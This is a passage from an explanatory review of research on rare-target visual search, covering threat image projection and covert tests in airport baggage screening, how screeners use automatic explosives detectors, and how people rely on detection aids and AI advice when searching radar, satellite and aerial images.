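Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) later measured how much the flaws matter in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. They asked 83 other screeners to search the same images, mixed with three times as many images without a threat. Threats lying at an unnatural angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without the misaligned threats. Misalignment therefore inflates scores only slightly, though guns lying in plain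 view on a tray may inflate them further.

### Do good scores go with finding real weapons?

Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests at the same airport, in which auditors hid guns, knives, bombs or other prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of an average screener of finding an item. If an average screener finds 79%, one who scores a standard deviation higher would find about 85%, and one who scores a standard deviation lower would find about 72%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

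Screeners with higher TIP scores tend to find more real threats. But screeners found a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

The 79% depends on how well the auditors hid things, so it isn't a fixed measure of the checkpoint's performance either. The odds of success in the most complex tests were only about an eighth of those in the simplest. An agency could raise or lower its failure rate by changing the mix of tests. Each screener also faced only two or three covert tests on average, far too few to judge individual performance.

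The US government had similar reservations about its own covert tests. GAO reported that in 2003 these tests were the TSA's main source of information on how well screeners detected threats, but that the TSA considered them a "snapshot" rather than a measure of performance. Two years later, according to GAO, the TSA had still not set performance targets for the tests.

Covert tests also measure parts of screening that TIP does not, such as pat-downs and hand searches. A tester may get a gun through the checkpoint because it was carried on the body, or because the X-ray screener spotted it but a colleague failed to find it in the bag. An overall failure rate for US checkpoints therefore can't be compared directly with a TIP miss rate. Buser and colleagues avoided part of this problem by excluding tests in which the auditor hid the item on the body.

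### A hit rate without a false-alarm rate

A screener can raise a TIP score by reporting more bags, without getting better at recognising threats. Suppose two screeners perform like readers A and B in the earlier example, with hit rates of 80% and 90% but the same d'. If the airport required a hit rate of 85%, it would send only the first for extra training, although the second causes twice as many needless searches.

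Airports could address this by recording false alarms too, but that is hard when threats are projected into passengers' own bags. The system at Buser's airport counted rejected bags but did not record why screeners rejected them. Many contained large bottles of liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out, so the screeners were right to stop them. Systems that insert images of complete bags can include harmless ones, so they can measure false alarms directly.

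Even when both hit and false alarm rates are known, d' can mislead. Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), summarises a 2020 laboratory experiment with 71 professional screeners. Each took the same kind of test twice, once with threats in half of the bags and once with threats in an eighth. When threats were rarer, the screeners' hit and false alarm rates fell, as expected, but their d' rose. Buser doubts that rarity makes people better at finding threats.

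A likelier explanation is that bags with threats vary more in how suspicious they look than harmless bags do. The usual formula for d' assumes equal variation, so that a change of criterion moves z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate) by the same amount. In this experiment, z(hit rate) moved only 0.65 times as much as z(false-alarm rate), so Buser used a version of d' that allows for the difference. A stable d' is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that baggage screeners' ability to tell threats from harmless bags has not changed.

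### Does detection fall with time at the screen?

EU rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. The limit probably comes from older experiments in which people watched for brief signals and began to miss them after 15 to 20 minutes.

The 2020 experiment tested professional screeners for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work, and the other worked straight through. Discrimination didn't fall in either group, and breaks made no difference to it, though the screeners who worked without them reported more distress. But over the first 20 minutes or so, screeners adopted a stricter criterion when threats were rare and a more lenient one when threats were common. The researchers had told them the prevalence at the start, so they seem to have adjusted mainly to what they saw, which is what TIP changes.

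Two studies used projected threats to test whether screeners at real airports get worse at detection over time. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), whose results Buser summarises, studied sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell by two percentage points over a session, but only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. Meuter and Lacherez had no false-alarm data, so they could not tell whether busy screeners became less willing to report a threat or worse at telling threats from harmless objects.

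In a four-month study published in 2023, Buser and colleagues let 22 screeners work in a quiet remote room for up to an hour at a time. Over 1,170 sessions, the screeners inspected about 250,000 images, including more than 6,000 projected threats. The hit rate again fell over time only when images came quickly, but this result deserves some caution because the coefficient printed in the thesis has the opposite sign. As a session went on, screeners also decided faster and rejected slightly fewer bags. This suggests a stricter criterion, although the rejected bags include those with forbidden liquids as well as false alarms.

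Because participants could stop whenever they felt tired, the results for long sessions come disproportionately from times when they felt able to continue. They worked for 35 minutes on average, and most thought about 30 minutes was ideal. The evidence supports a somewhat longer limit for screeners who can choose when to stop, but not a compulsory hour.

### Does seeding help screeners find real threats?

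An airport could test whether projections affect screeners' ability to find real weapons by changing the rate of projections at some checkpoints and comparing the results of covert tests. None of these studies did this. Buser's comparison shows that screeners who do well on projected images also tend to do well on covert tests, but this would be true even if projections had no effect on anyone's ability to find real weapons.

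Experiments give reasons to expect some benefit from projected threats. The new US screeners in the 2013 experiment did better when threats were common, and part of the improvement lasted. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a similar result in a simulation of security cameras. People missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25% when 25 appeared. But in both experiments the extra threats were of the same kind as those used to measure performance, whereas at an airport the benefit has to carry over from projected threats to real ones.

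The rate of projection also limits the benefit. The airport Buser studied projected threats into 2.9% of bags. At that rate, screeners at a US checkpoint would see roughly 4,000 projected threats for every real gun found, assuming one bag per passenger. Yet laboratory researchers still call 2.9% low prevalence. Guns made up only 10% to 15% of the stored images, so a projected gun would appear in about 0.3% to 0.4% of bags. Players of the mobile game Airport Scanner missed most items that appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags and found nearly all of those that appeared in more than 1%. Projected guns fall between those rates, which suggests that projection could help a good deal with weapons that would otherwise almost never appear, while still leaving them rare enough to miss. It offers less help with a new kind of bomb that nobody has added to the image library.

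Seeding probably also loosens the screeners' criterion, which would lead to more needless searches.

### A test with blood cells

An experiment outside airports tested whether habits learned from images with feedback carry over to images without it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran contests on a website that pays people to label medical images. The 290 participants looked for blasts, a cancerous type of white blood cell in this task. One-third of the images had known answers, and participants were told after each one whether they were right. They got no feedback on the other two-thirds, where the share of images showing a blast was always 20%.

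The researchers varied only the images with feedback, 20% of which showed blasts for some participants and 50% for others. In the images without feedback, the 20% groups missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly reported blasts in 10% to 15% of the other images. The 50% groups missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. Participants had therefore applied what they learned from the images with feedback to those without it, as TIP requires screeners to do.

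The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of feedback. Raising the share of blasts among the known images to 50% also raised their share among all the images a person saw, from 20% to 30%. Prizes depended only on performance on the known images, so when half of those showed blasts, reporting blasts more readily improved a person's chance of a prize. Both conditions also exist at airports, where projections make threats more common overall and TIP scores count only projected threats. The experiment differs from airport screening mainly in that blasts were far from rare, even at 20%, and that the known blood cells came from the same collection as the others, so participants couldn't learn a telltale look, as screeners might with projected bombs.

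Having more people label each image did not fully solve the problem. When Epping and colleagues combined yes-or-no answers from nine people in the 20% condition, the group still missed 28% of the blasts. In an earlier experiment with students at 10% prevalence, individuals missed 51% of blasts and a majority vote of seven missed even more, because voting helps only when most people see the target.

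A different correction worked better. Some participants estimated the probability that each cell was a blast, and the researchers used the known images to measure and correct the errors in these estimates, first for each person and then for the group's average. After both corrections, groups who had received 20% feedback missed about 9% of blasts, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. This method adjusts the criterion after people have answered, so they don't have to search differently. TIP could supply the known images for a similar correction at airports, but screeners would have to rate how suspicious each bag looked, and several of them would have to inspect the same bag.

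## Do automatic detectors help baggage screeners find threats?

Automatic detectors help baggage screeners most with explosives that are hard to recognise by eye. But screeners who can overrule the detector dismiss many of its correct alarms. In two experiments, they found a smaller share of the hard-to-recognise explosives than the detector would have found alone. Airports can avoid that loss by searching every bag that sets off an alarm, if the detector doesn't raise too many false ones.

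### What the detectors look for

Explosives detectors assess what an object is made of. According to the US National Academies, design standards for these detectors combine the object's density, total mass and shape. Guns and knives have more distinctive outlines, so detectors for them rely on shape. According to the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA), a research centre in Zurich, explosives detection is standard for hold baggage and increasingly common for cabin baggage, but shape-based detectors are only now becoming available. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) reported that airports were testing detectors for guns and knives, and Smiths Detection, a manufacturer, says in *Next major advance in checkpoint security* that their certification is under way.

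Older X-ray machines show a bag from one viewpoint, and newer ones add a second view from about 90 degrees away. Computed tomography (CT) takes hundreds of images from different angles and combines them into a three-dimensional picture that the screener can rotate. This helps the automatic detector because objects that overlap in a flat image appear separately in the three-dimensional one. *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage*, by Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger, describes CT as better at detecting explosives automatically, though its pictures are less sharp. Screeners found bombs about equally well with CT images and flat X-ray images.

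Detectors that meet C2, the European standard for X-ray machines that scan each bag from two angles, find 75% to 90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags, according to *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports and manufacturers told the researchers that CT could soon bring the false alarm rate below 5%. EU rules let passengers leave laptops in their bags at checkpoints with C2 detectors, and liquids too where the detectors meet C3, the CT standard.

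### Marks, alarms and automatic searches

A detector can draw a red frame around the suspicious place, which researchers call a direct cue, or it can raise an alarm for the whole bag and leave the screener to find the threat, which they call an indirect cue. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes the output of the CT detection software for checked bags only as a decision between alarm and no alarm.

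With either kind of cue, the airport must also choose whether the screener or the detector decides what happens after an alarm. In on-screen resolution, the screener examines the image to decide whether the alarm is justified. With an automatic decision, every bag that sets off an alarm goes to a second screener, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosives. Most countries use automatic decisions for cabin baggage, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), but some use on-screen resolution because the detectors raise so many false alarms.

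In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared on-screen resolution and automatic decisions with unaided screening, using professional screeners from two international airports. Experienced screeners already found complete bombs well, so the detector helped them only with bare explosives, which have no wires, battery or detonator attached. Screeners with less than a year in the job found more of both with the detector. Automatic decisions led to better detection than on-screen resolution or no detector, but also to slightly more false alarms.

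Part of that advantage is built in, because when the decision is automatic, the screener can add to the detector's finds but can't cancel them.

### Why do screeners dismiss correct alarms?

In a study published in 2020, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger asked professional screeners to search for bombs, bare explosives, guns and knives with one of three simulated detectors. The first resembled the C2 machines in use. The second raised fewer false alarms but missed more explosives. The third worked like the first but was active for only a quarter of the bags, as it might be if an airport chose bags by passenger and flight risk. Huegli's summary in the CASRA newsletter gives these figures:

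| | Typical C2 detector | Fewer false alarms | Active for a quarter of bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives marked | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| Harmless bags marked | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Marks that were correct | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Marks after which screeners reported a threat | 28% | 48% | 32% |

The first two detectors have the same discrimination, a d' of about 1.9, and differ only in their criterion.

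Screeners found between 79% and 88% of the complete bombs, whichever detector they had. Even if they found every bomb the third detector marked, they must also have found at least 73% of those it left unmarked. The missing marks therefore can't have greatly hurt their detection of a threat they knew well.

Bare explosives were harder to find because they often look like any other lump of organic material. The first two detectors helped a lot, but with the typical C2 detector, screeners ignored about half of the correct marks on bare explosives and found fewer of them than the detector had marked. Radiologists also tended to dismiss correct marks when the marked cancer didn't look like cancer.

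Huegli attributes the dismissed marks to a "cry-wolf effect", in which people who have seen many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones. As evidence, he points out that the share of marks that screeners accepted closely followed the share that were correct. That match is weak evidence, because a perfect screener would also have reported a threat after exactly 30% or 50% of the marks, the same shares of marked bags that contained explosives. The dismissed marks on bare explosives are stronger evidence, but screeners might have dismissed many of them anyway because the explosives looked harmless.

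If false alarms make screeners dismissive, the problem should be worse at airports. The detectors' figures imply that about 9% of the images in the experiment contained explosives. CASRA estimates that the share at a checkpoint is about 1% to 2%, and nearly all of those are projected images or covert tests. At that rate, only 4% to 8% of the typical C2 detector's alarms would be correct.

The many false marks had little effect on how often screeners called for needless searches. The typical C2 detector marked four times as many harmless bags as the other two, yet screeners sent about the same share of harmless bags for a search with all three detectors. They accepted correct marks more often than false ones, so they weren't ignoring marks at random.

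### Bombs hidden in laptops and kettles

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested screeners on targets that were harder to see. They hid every threat inside an electronic device, such as a laptop or a water kettle, where the casing and circuits can conceal the parts of a bomb. Ninety-eight screeners from one international airport each searched 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife. One group searched devices in trays without a detector, a second searched devices in trays with a detector, and a third searched devices inside packed bags with a detector.

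The detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images. The researchers told the screeners the detector's hit and false alarm rates and gave them 56 practice images with feedback.

| Share of images on which screeners reported a threat | Device in a tray, with detector | Device in a bag, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, marked | 58% | 46% |
| Bomb, unmarked | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless, marked | 13% | 8% |
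| Harmless, unmarked | 9% | 3% |

Overall, these rates mean that screeners with the detector found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, although the detector had marked 75%. Screeners without a detector found fewer of the bombs in trays, so the detector helped there. It also nearly doubled the false alarm rate.

Screeners using a detector missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute these misses to over-reliance on the detector, but the experiment can't establish that. Screeners without a detector also missed roughly half or more of the bombs in trays, so those with one might have missed close to 60% anyway. No group searched packed bags without a detector, so the 82% has no comparison. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs.

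Screeners seem to have demanded more evidence before reporting anything when the devices were in bags, perhaps because almost every packed bag contains something slightly odd. On unmarked images, d' was about 1.1 for trays and 1.0 for bags, while the criterion rose from 0.8 to 1.4. Marked images show the same pattern, with a d' of about 1.3 in both conditions. One might have expected the clutter of a packed bag mainly to reduce discrimination rather than raise the criterion.

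The detector looked only for explosives and never marked an image with a gun or a knife. Screeners with the detector found about as many guns and knives as those without it. All three groups were very good at finding guns, and they found knives slightly better when the devices were in bags.

### A knife in a bag marked for explosives

An explosives detector can also raise a false alarm on a bag that contains a different threat. The screener may decide that the red frame surrounds a harmless bottle of shampoo and clear the bag without noticing a knife in another corner.

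Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 professional screeners and analyzed the results from 99. Each screener searched 534 images, including 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives. The detector marked 48 of the bombs and made 32 false marks for each of three groups. The false marks were all on harmless bags for one group, all on bags with a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image for another, and split evenly between the two kinds of bag for the third.

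The miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher in both groups with misplaced marks than in the group without them. For guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, the only significant difference was between the third group and the group with no misplaced marks.

In the second group, half of the knives were in bags with a misplaced mark, compared with a quarter in the third. If a mark distracted screeners only while they searched that bag, the marks should have caused the third group to miss about half as many knives as the second, yet the third group did no better. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the second group learned that a false mark always meant the bag held another threat, while those in the third had no such rule to follow. With only about 33 screeners in each group, chance is another possible explanation.

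The results also do not show how a misplaced mark causes a miss. It might draw the screener's eyes away from the knife, or the screener might stop searching after dealing with the mark. Response times did not differ between the groups, and the researchers did not track eye movements.

An earlier study by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), summarised by Huegli and colleagues, found a larger effect. Students searched greyscale X-ray images for knives with an aid that was also designed to detect knives. Correct marks helped, especially if the aid was reliable, but the students missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place. Professional training may have protected the screeners in the newer experiment, but they also had colour images and knew that their aid was designed to detect something else.

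The screeners in the 2025 experiment were good at finding bombs that the detector had left unmarked. They found 90% to 93% of all the bombs, so they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. Unlike the bombs in the 2022 experiment, these were not inside electronic devices, and they appeared in 12% of the images rather than 4%. Both differences would make them easier to find.

### How well could a person and an aid do together?

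A person can find more targets with an aid than without one and still not use the aid well. To measure how well people use an aid, researchers calculate the best result that a person and the aid could achieve by combining their evidence, then compare it with people's actual results.

Suppose that the person's evidence and the aid's evidence each vary with a standard deviation of 1, and that a target raises them on average by d'person and d'aid. If their errors are unrelated, the best rule is to multiply each one's evidence by its own d' and add the results. A target then raises the total by d'person² + d'aid², and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing the first by the second gives

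d'ideal = √(d'person² + d'aid²)

Bartlett and McCarley used this benchmark in three experiments with 113 people (*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, 2017). Participants judged whether a square of random dots had more orange or more blue dots. Half of the images had more orange and half had more blue, so neither answer was rare. The aid was right 93% of the time (a d' of 3), and the participants knew this.

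| | Approximate d' |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 2.2 |
| Person with the aid | 2.7 |
| Aid alone | 3.0 |
| Best possible use of the aid's yes-or-no answers | 3.4 |
| Ideal combination of all the evidence | 3.7 |

The aid improved people's performance, but only by about a third as much as it could have. They would have done better by ignoring the images and giving the aid's answer every time. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was, but this did not help.

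People were rightly more willing to say "orange" when the aid indicated "orange", but they shifted their criterion only about half as far as they should have. The best criterion for using the aid's answers was 1.2 in either direction, and theirs averaged about 0.6.

Ideal use of an aid can mean catching fewer of its mistakes. With orange as the target, people working unaided identified 82% of the orange images. By the d' formula, they would have caught about 69% of the orange images that the aid wrongly called "blue" with the criterion they actually used after that answer, but only about 46% with the ideal criterion. An ideal user misses more of these images but makes up for it by accepting more of the aid's correct answers, because the aid is usually right. So a fall in the detection of unmarked targets does not by itself prove that people trust an aid too much.

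This ideal treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. At an airport, missing a threat is worse, so an ideal screener would need less evidence to report a threat in an unmarked bag than the dot experiments imply.

Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, applied the method to colour X-ray images of bags, some of which contained a knife. The aid was again right 93% of the time, but it gave only a written verdict, an indirect cue. People fell even further short of the ideal than in the dot task. Their performance was closest to that of the least efficient model the researchers tested, in which a person performs as if they settled each disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. For example, if a screener alone found 70% of the knives and the aid found 93%, the two together would find only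 about 82%.

The result was similar across three experiments that varied when the verdict appeared, how sure people were of what the target would look like, and how common the knives were. A written verdict may be especially hard to use in a search, because someone who has looked through the bag and found nothing doesn't know where to look again. A red frame would show them where, but none of the experiments included one.

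*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People performed better with the two more reliable aids, but their use of the aid came closer to ideal as its reliability fell. This is because the best way to use a useless aid is to ignore it, which people are able to do.

The benchmark also assumes that the person and the aid make unrelated errors, which may not hold for real detectors. It held in the dot task because the researchers generated the aid's errors at random. If a detector and a screener tend to miss the same bags, even combining their judgements perfectly would help less than the benchmark predicts. Explosives detectors may come closer to meeting the assumption than mammography software does, since they measure a material's density while screeners rely heavily on recognising parts.

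### Should the screener or the machine decide?

The figures from the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what automatic decisions would have achieved if every marked bag had gone for a hand search, the search had always found any bomb, and screeners had treated unmarked bags as they did in the experiment.

| | Device in a tray | Device in a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, screener decides on marks | 54% | 39% |
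| Bombs found, every marked bag searched | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless bags searched, screener decides on marks | 9% | 4% |
| Harmless bags searched, every marked bag searched | 18% | 13% |

The gain is large, which is why Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners send every bag the detector marks for explosives to further inspection. Opening those bags might also reveal some of the knives that screeners miss in them. But they still want screeners to look for bombs in unmarked images, and the estimated gain depends on screeners doing this. Screeners may put less effort into looking for explosives if they know a machine is checking for them.

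The main drawback of automatic decisions is the number of hand searches they require. According to CASRA, searching 20% of bags by hand is impractical, but computer simulations suggest that airports could search about 5% without extra staff. CT detectors with false alarm rates below 5% would therefore make automatic decisions much easier to adopt.

CT would not make resolving alarms on screen reliable in the same way. If fewer than half of a detector's marks are correct, CASRA advises airports to give screeners clear instructions to send on every marked bag. With explosives in 1% to 2% of images, a detector that finds 80% of them would need a false alarm rate of about 0.8% to 1.6% for half of its marks to be correct. At a false alarm rate of 4%, between 71% and 83% of its marks would be wrong.

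Detectors for guns and knives will add their own false alarms. Huegli and colleagues argue that airports could search every bag marked by either kind of detector without hiring more staff. But if each kind marked a different 5% of harmless bags, the total would be 10%, twice the rate that was manageable in the simulations.

These estimates come from simulated checkpoints and simulated detectors, and Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, co-authored all four experiments that tested professional screeners. A trial that assigned real checkpoints to one policy or the other and compared their covert test results would be a much stronger basis for choosing between the policies.

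## Do detection aids help people search aerial and satellite images?

Detection aids can save analysts a lot of time when they search a large area for one kind of site. In experiments where people looked at every image themselves, the benefits were smaller and less consistent. Much of that research came from the armed forces, which wanted software to find vehicles and missile launchers because they had more images than their analysts could examine.

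### Finding a launcher in radar images

After the Gulf War of 1991, there was no evidence that US forces had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) tested whether an aid would help people find such a launcher in aerial radar images, where vehicles appear as small bright shapes. Twelve volunteers had to click on the launcher in each image, which also contained two other vehicles. They saw 180 images, each with four boxes drawn by the aid, and the same 180 images without boxes.

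With or without the aid, the volunteers located the launcher in 79% of the images and took about 5.5 seconds. But the aid made them more confident. Where scattered trees cluttered the image, average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 on a six-point scale, while accuracy went from 63% to 62%.

See and colleagues then divided the images according to what the boxes surrounded.

| Launchers correctly located | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | All |
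|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four boxes, none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Boxes on the launcher and one other vehicle | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

They concluded that an aid whose marks are all false is worse than no aid. The table doesn't establish this, because the top row covers all 180 images and each of the other rows covers a different set of 60. The software may have failed on images that were also hard for people. On open ground, people found every launcher when all the boxes were wrong, which suggests those images were easy. A fair test would have compared each set of 60 with the same 60 images without boxes.

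Earlier experiments reviewed by See and colleagues suggest that false marks can cancel out an aid's benefit. In a 1986 study by Jauer and colleagues, people correctly designated 67% of targets without an aid, 93% with an aid that made no false marks, 90% when it made one false mark per image, and 67% when it made three. In a 1980 study by Fulkerson, people looked for targets such as surface-to-air missile sites, and the aid significantly improved their performance only when it made a single false mark per image. Fulkerson's aid always marked the real target, so the study did not test what happens when an aid misses one.

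### What trained analysts did with the marks

Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2008), in *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids*, tested people who had interpreted radar images in the military. They excluded five who knew too little about the targets, leaving 20. Each person examined 72 images containing 10 to 18 vehicles each, and marked the tanks and armoured carriers but not the trucks and bulldozers. A simulated aid marked 80% of the targets with red ellipses, and 80% of its marks were correct.

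The analysts reported 84% of the marked targets and about 40% of the harmless vehicles that the aid marked. Since they found about 79% of all the targets, they must have found about 59% of the unmarked ones. No one did the task without an aid, so the gap between 84% and 59% could mean that marks helped analysts find targets, that they were more likely to miss a target when the aid left it unmarked than they would have been with no aid, or both.

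Eye tracking of nine of the analysts showed that they looked at a typical marked target for 3.6 seconds and an unmarked one for 2.7 seconds. They never looked at about 6% of the vehicles, whether marked or unmarked. If they missed about 41% of the unmarked targets, they must have looked at most of the ones they missed and decided they were harmless. Many radiologists seem to have done the same with unmarked cancers. But the vehicles in these images were numerous, and they were fairly easy to locate but hard to identify. An analyst searching mostly empty terrain has more opportunity to overlook a target altogether.

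### Marked targets and more important ones

An aid designed to find one kind of target may draw attention away from another. In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel fly a simulated uncrewed aircraft and search for camouflaged targets in the terrain below. The display pointed to some of the targets they had been told to expect. Some scenes also contained an unexpected, more important target, which the display never pointed to.

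The cues helped people find expected targets but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were right 75% of the time than when they were always right. People also relied more on reliable cues when the terrain was more realistic. The airport screeners who missed knives in bags marked for explosives had a similar problem, because the marks were for a different threat.

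Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, found a related trade-off with headset cues for finding an object in a room. The cues that helped people most when correct were also the ones people followed most often when the cues were incorrect.

Marks may do more harm than good when a target is easy to see. Maltz and Shinar (2003) had people search aerial images, varying the difficulty of the search and the reliability of the aid. People relied on the marks more when the task was harder and when they thought the aid was more reliable. Marks generally helped in difficult searches and reduced performance in easy ones, so Maltz and Shinar recommended using an aid only when the task is hard enough to justify the distraction. The results of See and colleagues only partly fit this advice. Their aid didn't help on open ground, where people already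 found 95% of the launchers, but it also didn't help among scattered trees.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

People can also trust an aid too little. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed students photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. The photographs were taken from the ground, but the task resembles searching aerial images for a hidden vehicle.

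Nearly 275 students took part in three experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2002. At the end, students could choose to have their reward depend on their own answers or on the aid's. Among those told that the aid had performed far better than they had, about four in five still chose their own answers. Yet when asked beforehand, students had expected an automated aid to do better than a human one. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they notice and remember its errors.

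Dzindolet and colleagues tested this idea in three further studies, published as *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). Students initially trusted the aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err, for example because a shadow can be shaped like a person. The explanation restored trust and made students rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted. Such explanations can therefore correct unwarranted distrust, but they don't help people tell a good aid from a bad one.

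This creates a difficulty for designers. An aid is most useful when its errors are unrelated to the person's, according to the formula for combining their evidence. But such an aid will sometimes miss a soldier standing in plain view, and mistakes like that make people stop relying on it.

### What has changed in the software

See and colleagues tested an aid that looked for pixels much brighter than their surroundings and grouped them into possible vehicles. It could not tell a launcher from a truck. Other programs of that era relied on features that engineers chose by hand, such as edges or shapes, and struggled when a target appeared at a new angle or against an unfamiliar background. Deep neural networks instead learn features from labelled examples. By 2017 they could identify objects such as aircraft and storage tanks in a standard set of aerial images with about 99% accuracy.

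The older figures for software performance are therefore out of date. The findings about people may be less dated, because Setter and colleagues, like many other researchers, simulated the aid and set its error rate themselves. Better software changes how often people encounter errors and which objects cause them. It also makes it possible for people to skip most of the images, which none of these experiments tested.

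### Searching 90,000 square kilometres of China

In 2017, Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri used a neural network in a four-step search for surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images of south-eastern China. These sites often have four to six launch pads arranged in a ring around a radar, a pattern that is easy to recognise from above.

1. The researchers trained the network on fewer than 100 images of known Chinese sites, along with images of nearby land without one.
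2. The network examined about 19.6 million overlapping image tiles and flagged about 9,300.
3. A second program grouped neighbouring flags into about 2,100 candidate locations and ranked them.
4. People with no experience of image analysis looked through the candidates and decided which were missile sites.

The review took an average of about 42 minutes, or just over a second per candidate. *Application of deep convolutional neural networks to automatic feature/object detection*, a University of Missouri thesis on the same search, reports that it was 80 times faster than a conventional visual search and equally accurate. beSpacific's *AI Can Help Hunt Down Missile Sites in China* carried a news report that called the algorithms "hundreds of times faster" than people, but the 80-fold figure describes people and software working together. That figure excludes the work of collecting and checking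 the training images.

Both searches had an F1 score of about 90%. This score combines the share of real sites that people found with the share of their reports that were correct:

F1 = 2 × sites found / (2 × sites found + false reports + sites missed)

The area contained only 16 known sites, according to a follow-up by the same group, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020). Someone who found 14 of them and made one false report would have an F1 score of about 90%, as would someone who found all 16 and made three or four false reports. The F1 score alone can't distinguish these results, although an intelligence agency would care a great deal about the two missed sites.

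Sixteen sites among 2,100 candidates is a prevalence of about 0.8%, not far above that of cancer in breast screening. The software had removed nearly all of the empty land, but its users still had to search for rare targets. At a second per candidate, they were also working fast enough to make the hasty key presses that Fleck and Mitroff observed. The distinctive shape of the sites probably helped them avoid mistakes, but people looking for something that resembles an ordinary building might not have that help.

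Cannaday and colleagues improved the list by also training networks to find parts of a site, such as launch pads and missiles, and combining these detections with those of whole sites. This reduced the error rate by more than 85% while keeping all 16 sites. They tested the method on the same part of China, so it may do less well elsewhere, and they did not measure what people found using the software's list.

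### Land that nobody looks at

In this kind of search, the software selects which parts of the image a person sees, as it does in the breast screening schemes where it clears low-risk mammograms. Training people to rely less on the software would therefore not help them find missile sites it failed to flag.

What the network misses depends partly on its training. Marcum and colleagues collected 2,570 valid missile sites around the world but excluded 361 whose launch pads were too far apart to fit in the window the network could examine at once. People looking at a wider view would not have this limitation. A country that knew how such a network worked might also build sites that look different from those in the training set.

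It is hard to check how many sites a network has missed. An agency could ask analysts to search a random sample of the rejected land, but with one known site per 5,600 square kilometres, a sample of 1% of the area would probably contain none. Testing the network on known sites takes much less work, but people have already found those sites, so they may be easier to detect than the ones still unknown.

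### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

Experiments on military identification test how people use advice about an object already in front of them. Horowitz and Kahn ran one in 2022, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was wrong half the time.

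People with the least background in AI were somewhat inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background were the most likely to rely on it too much, following it even when it was wrong, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most background.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

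| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were correct | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

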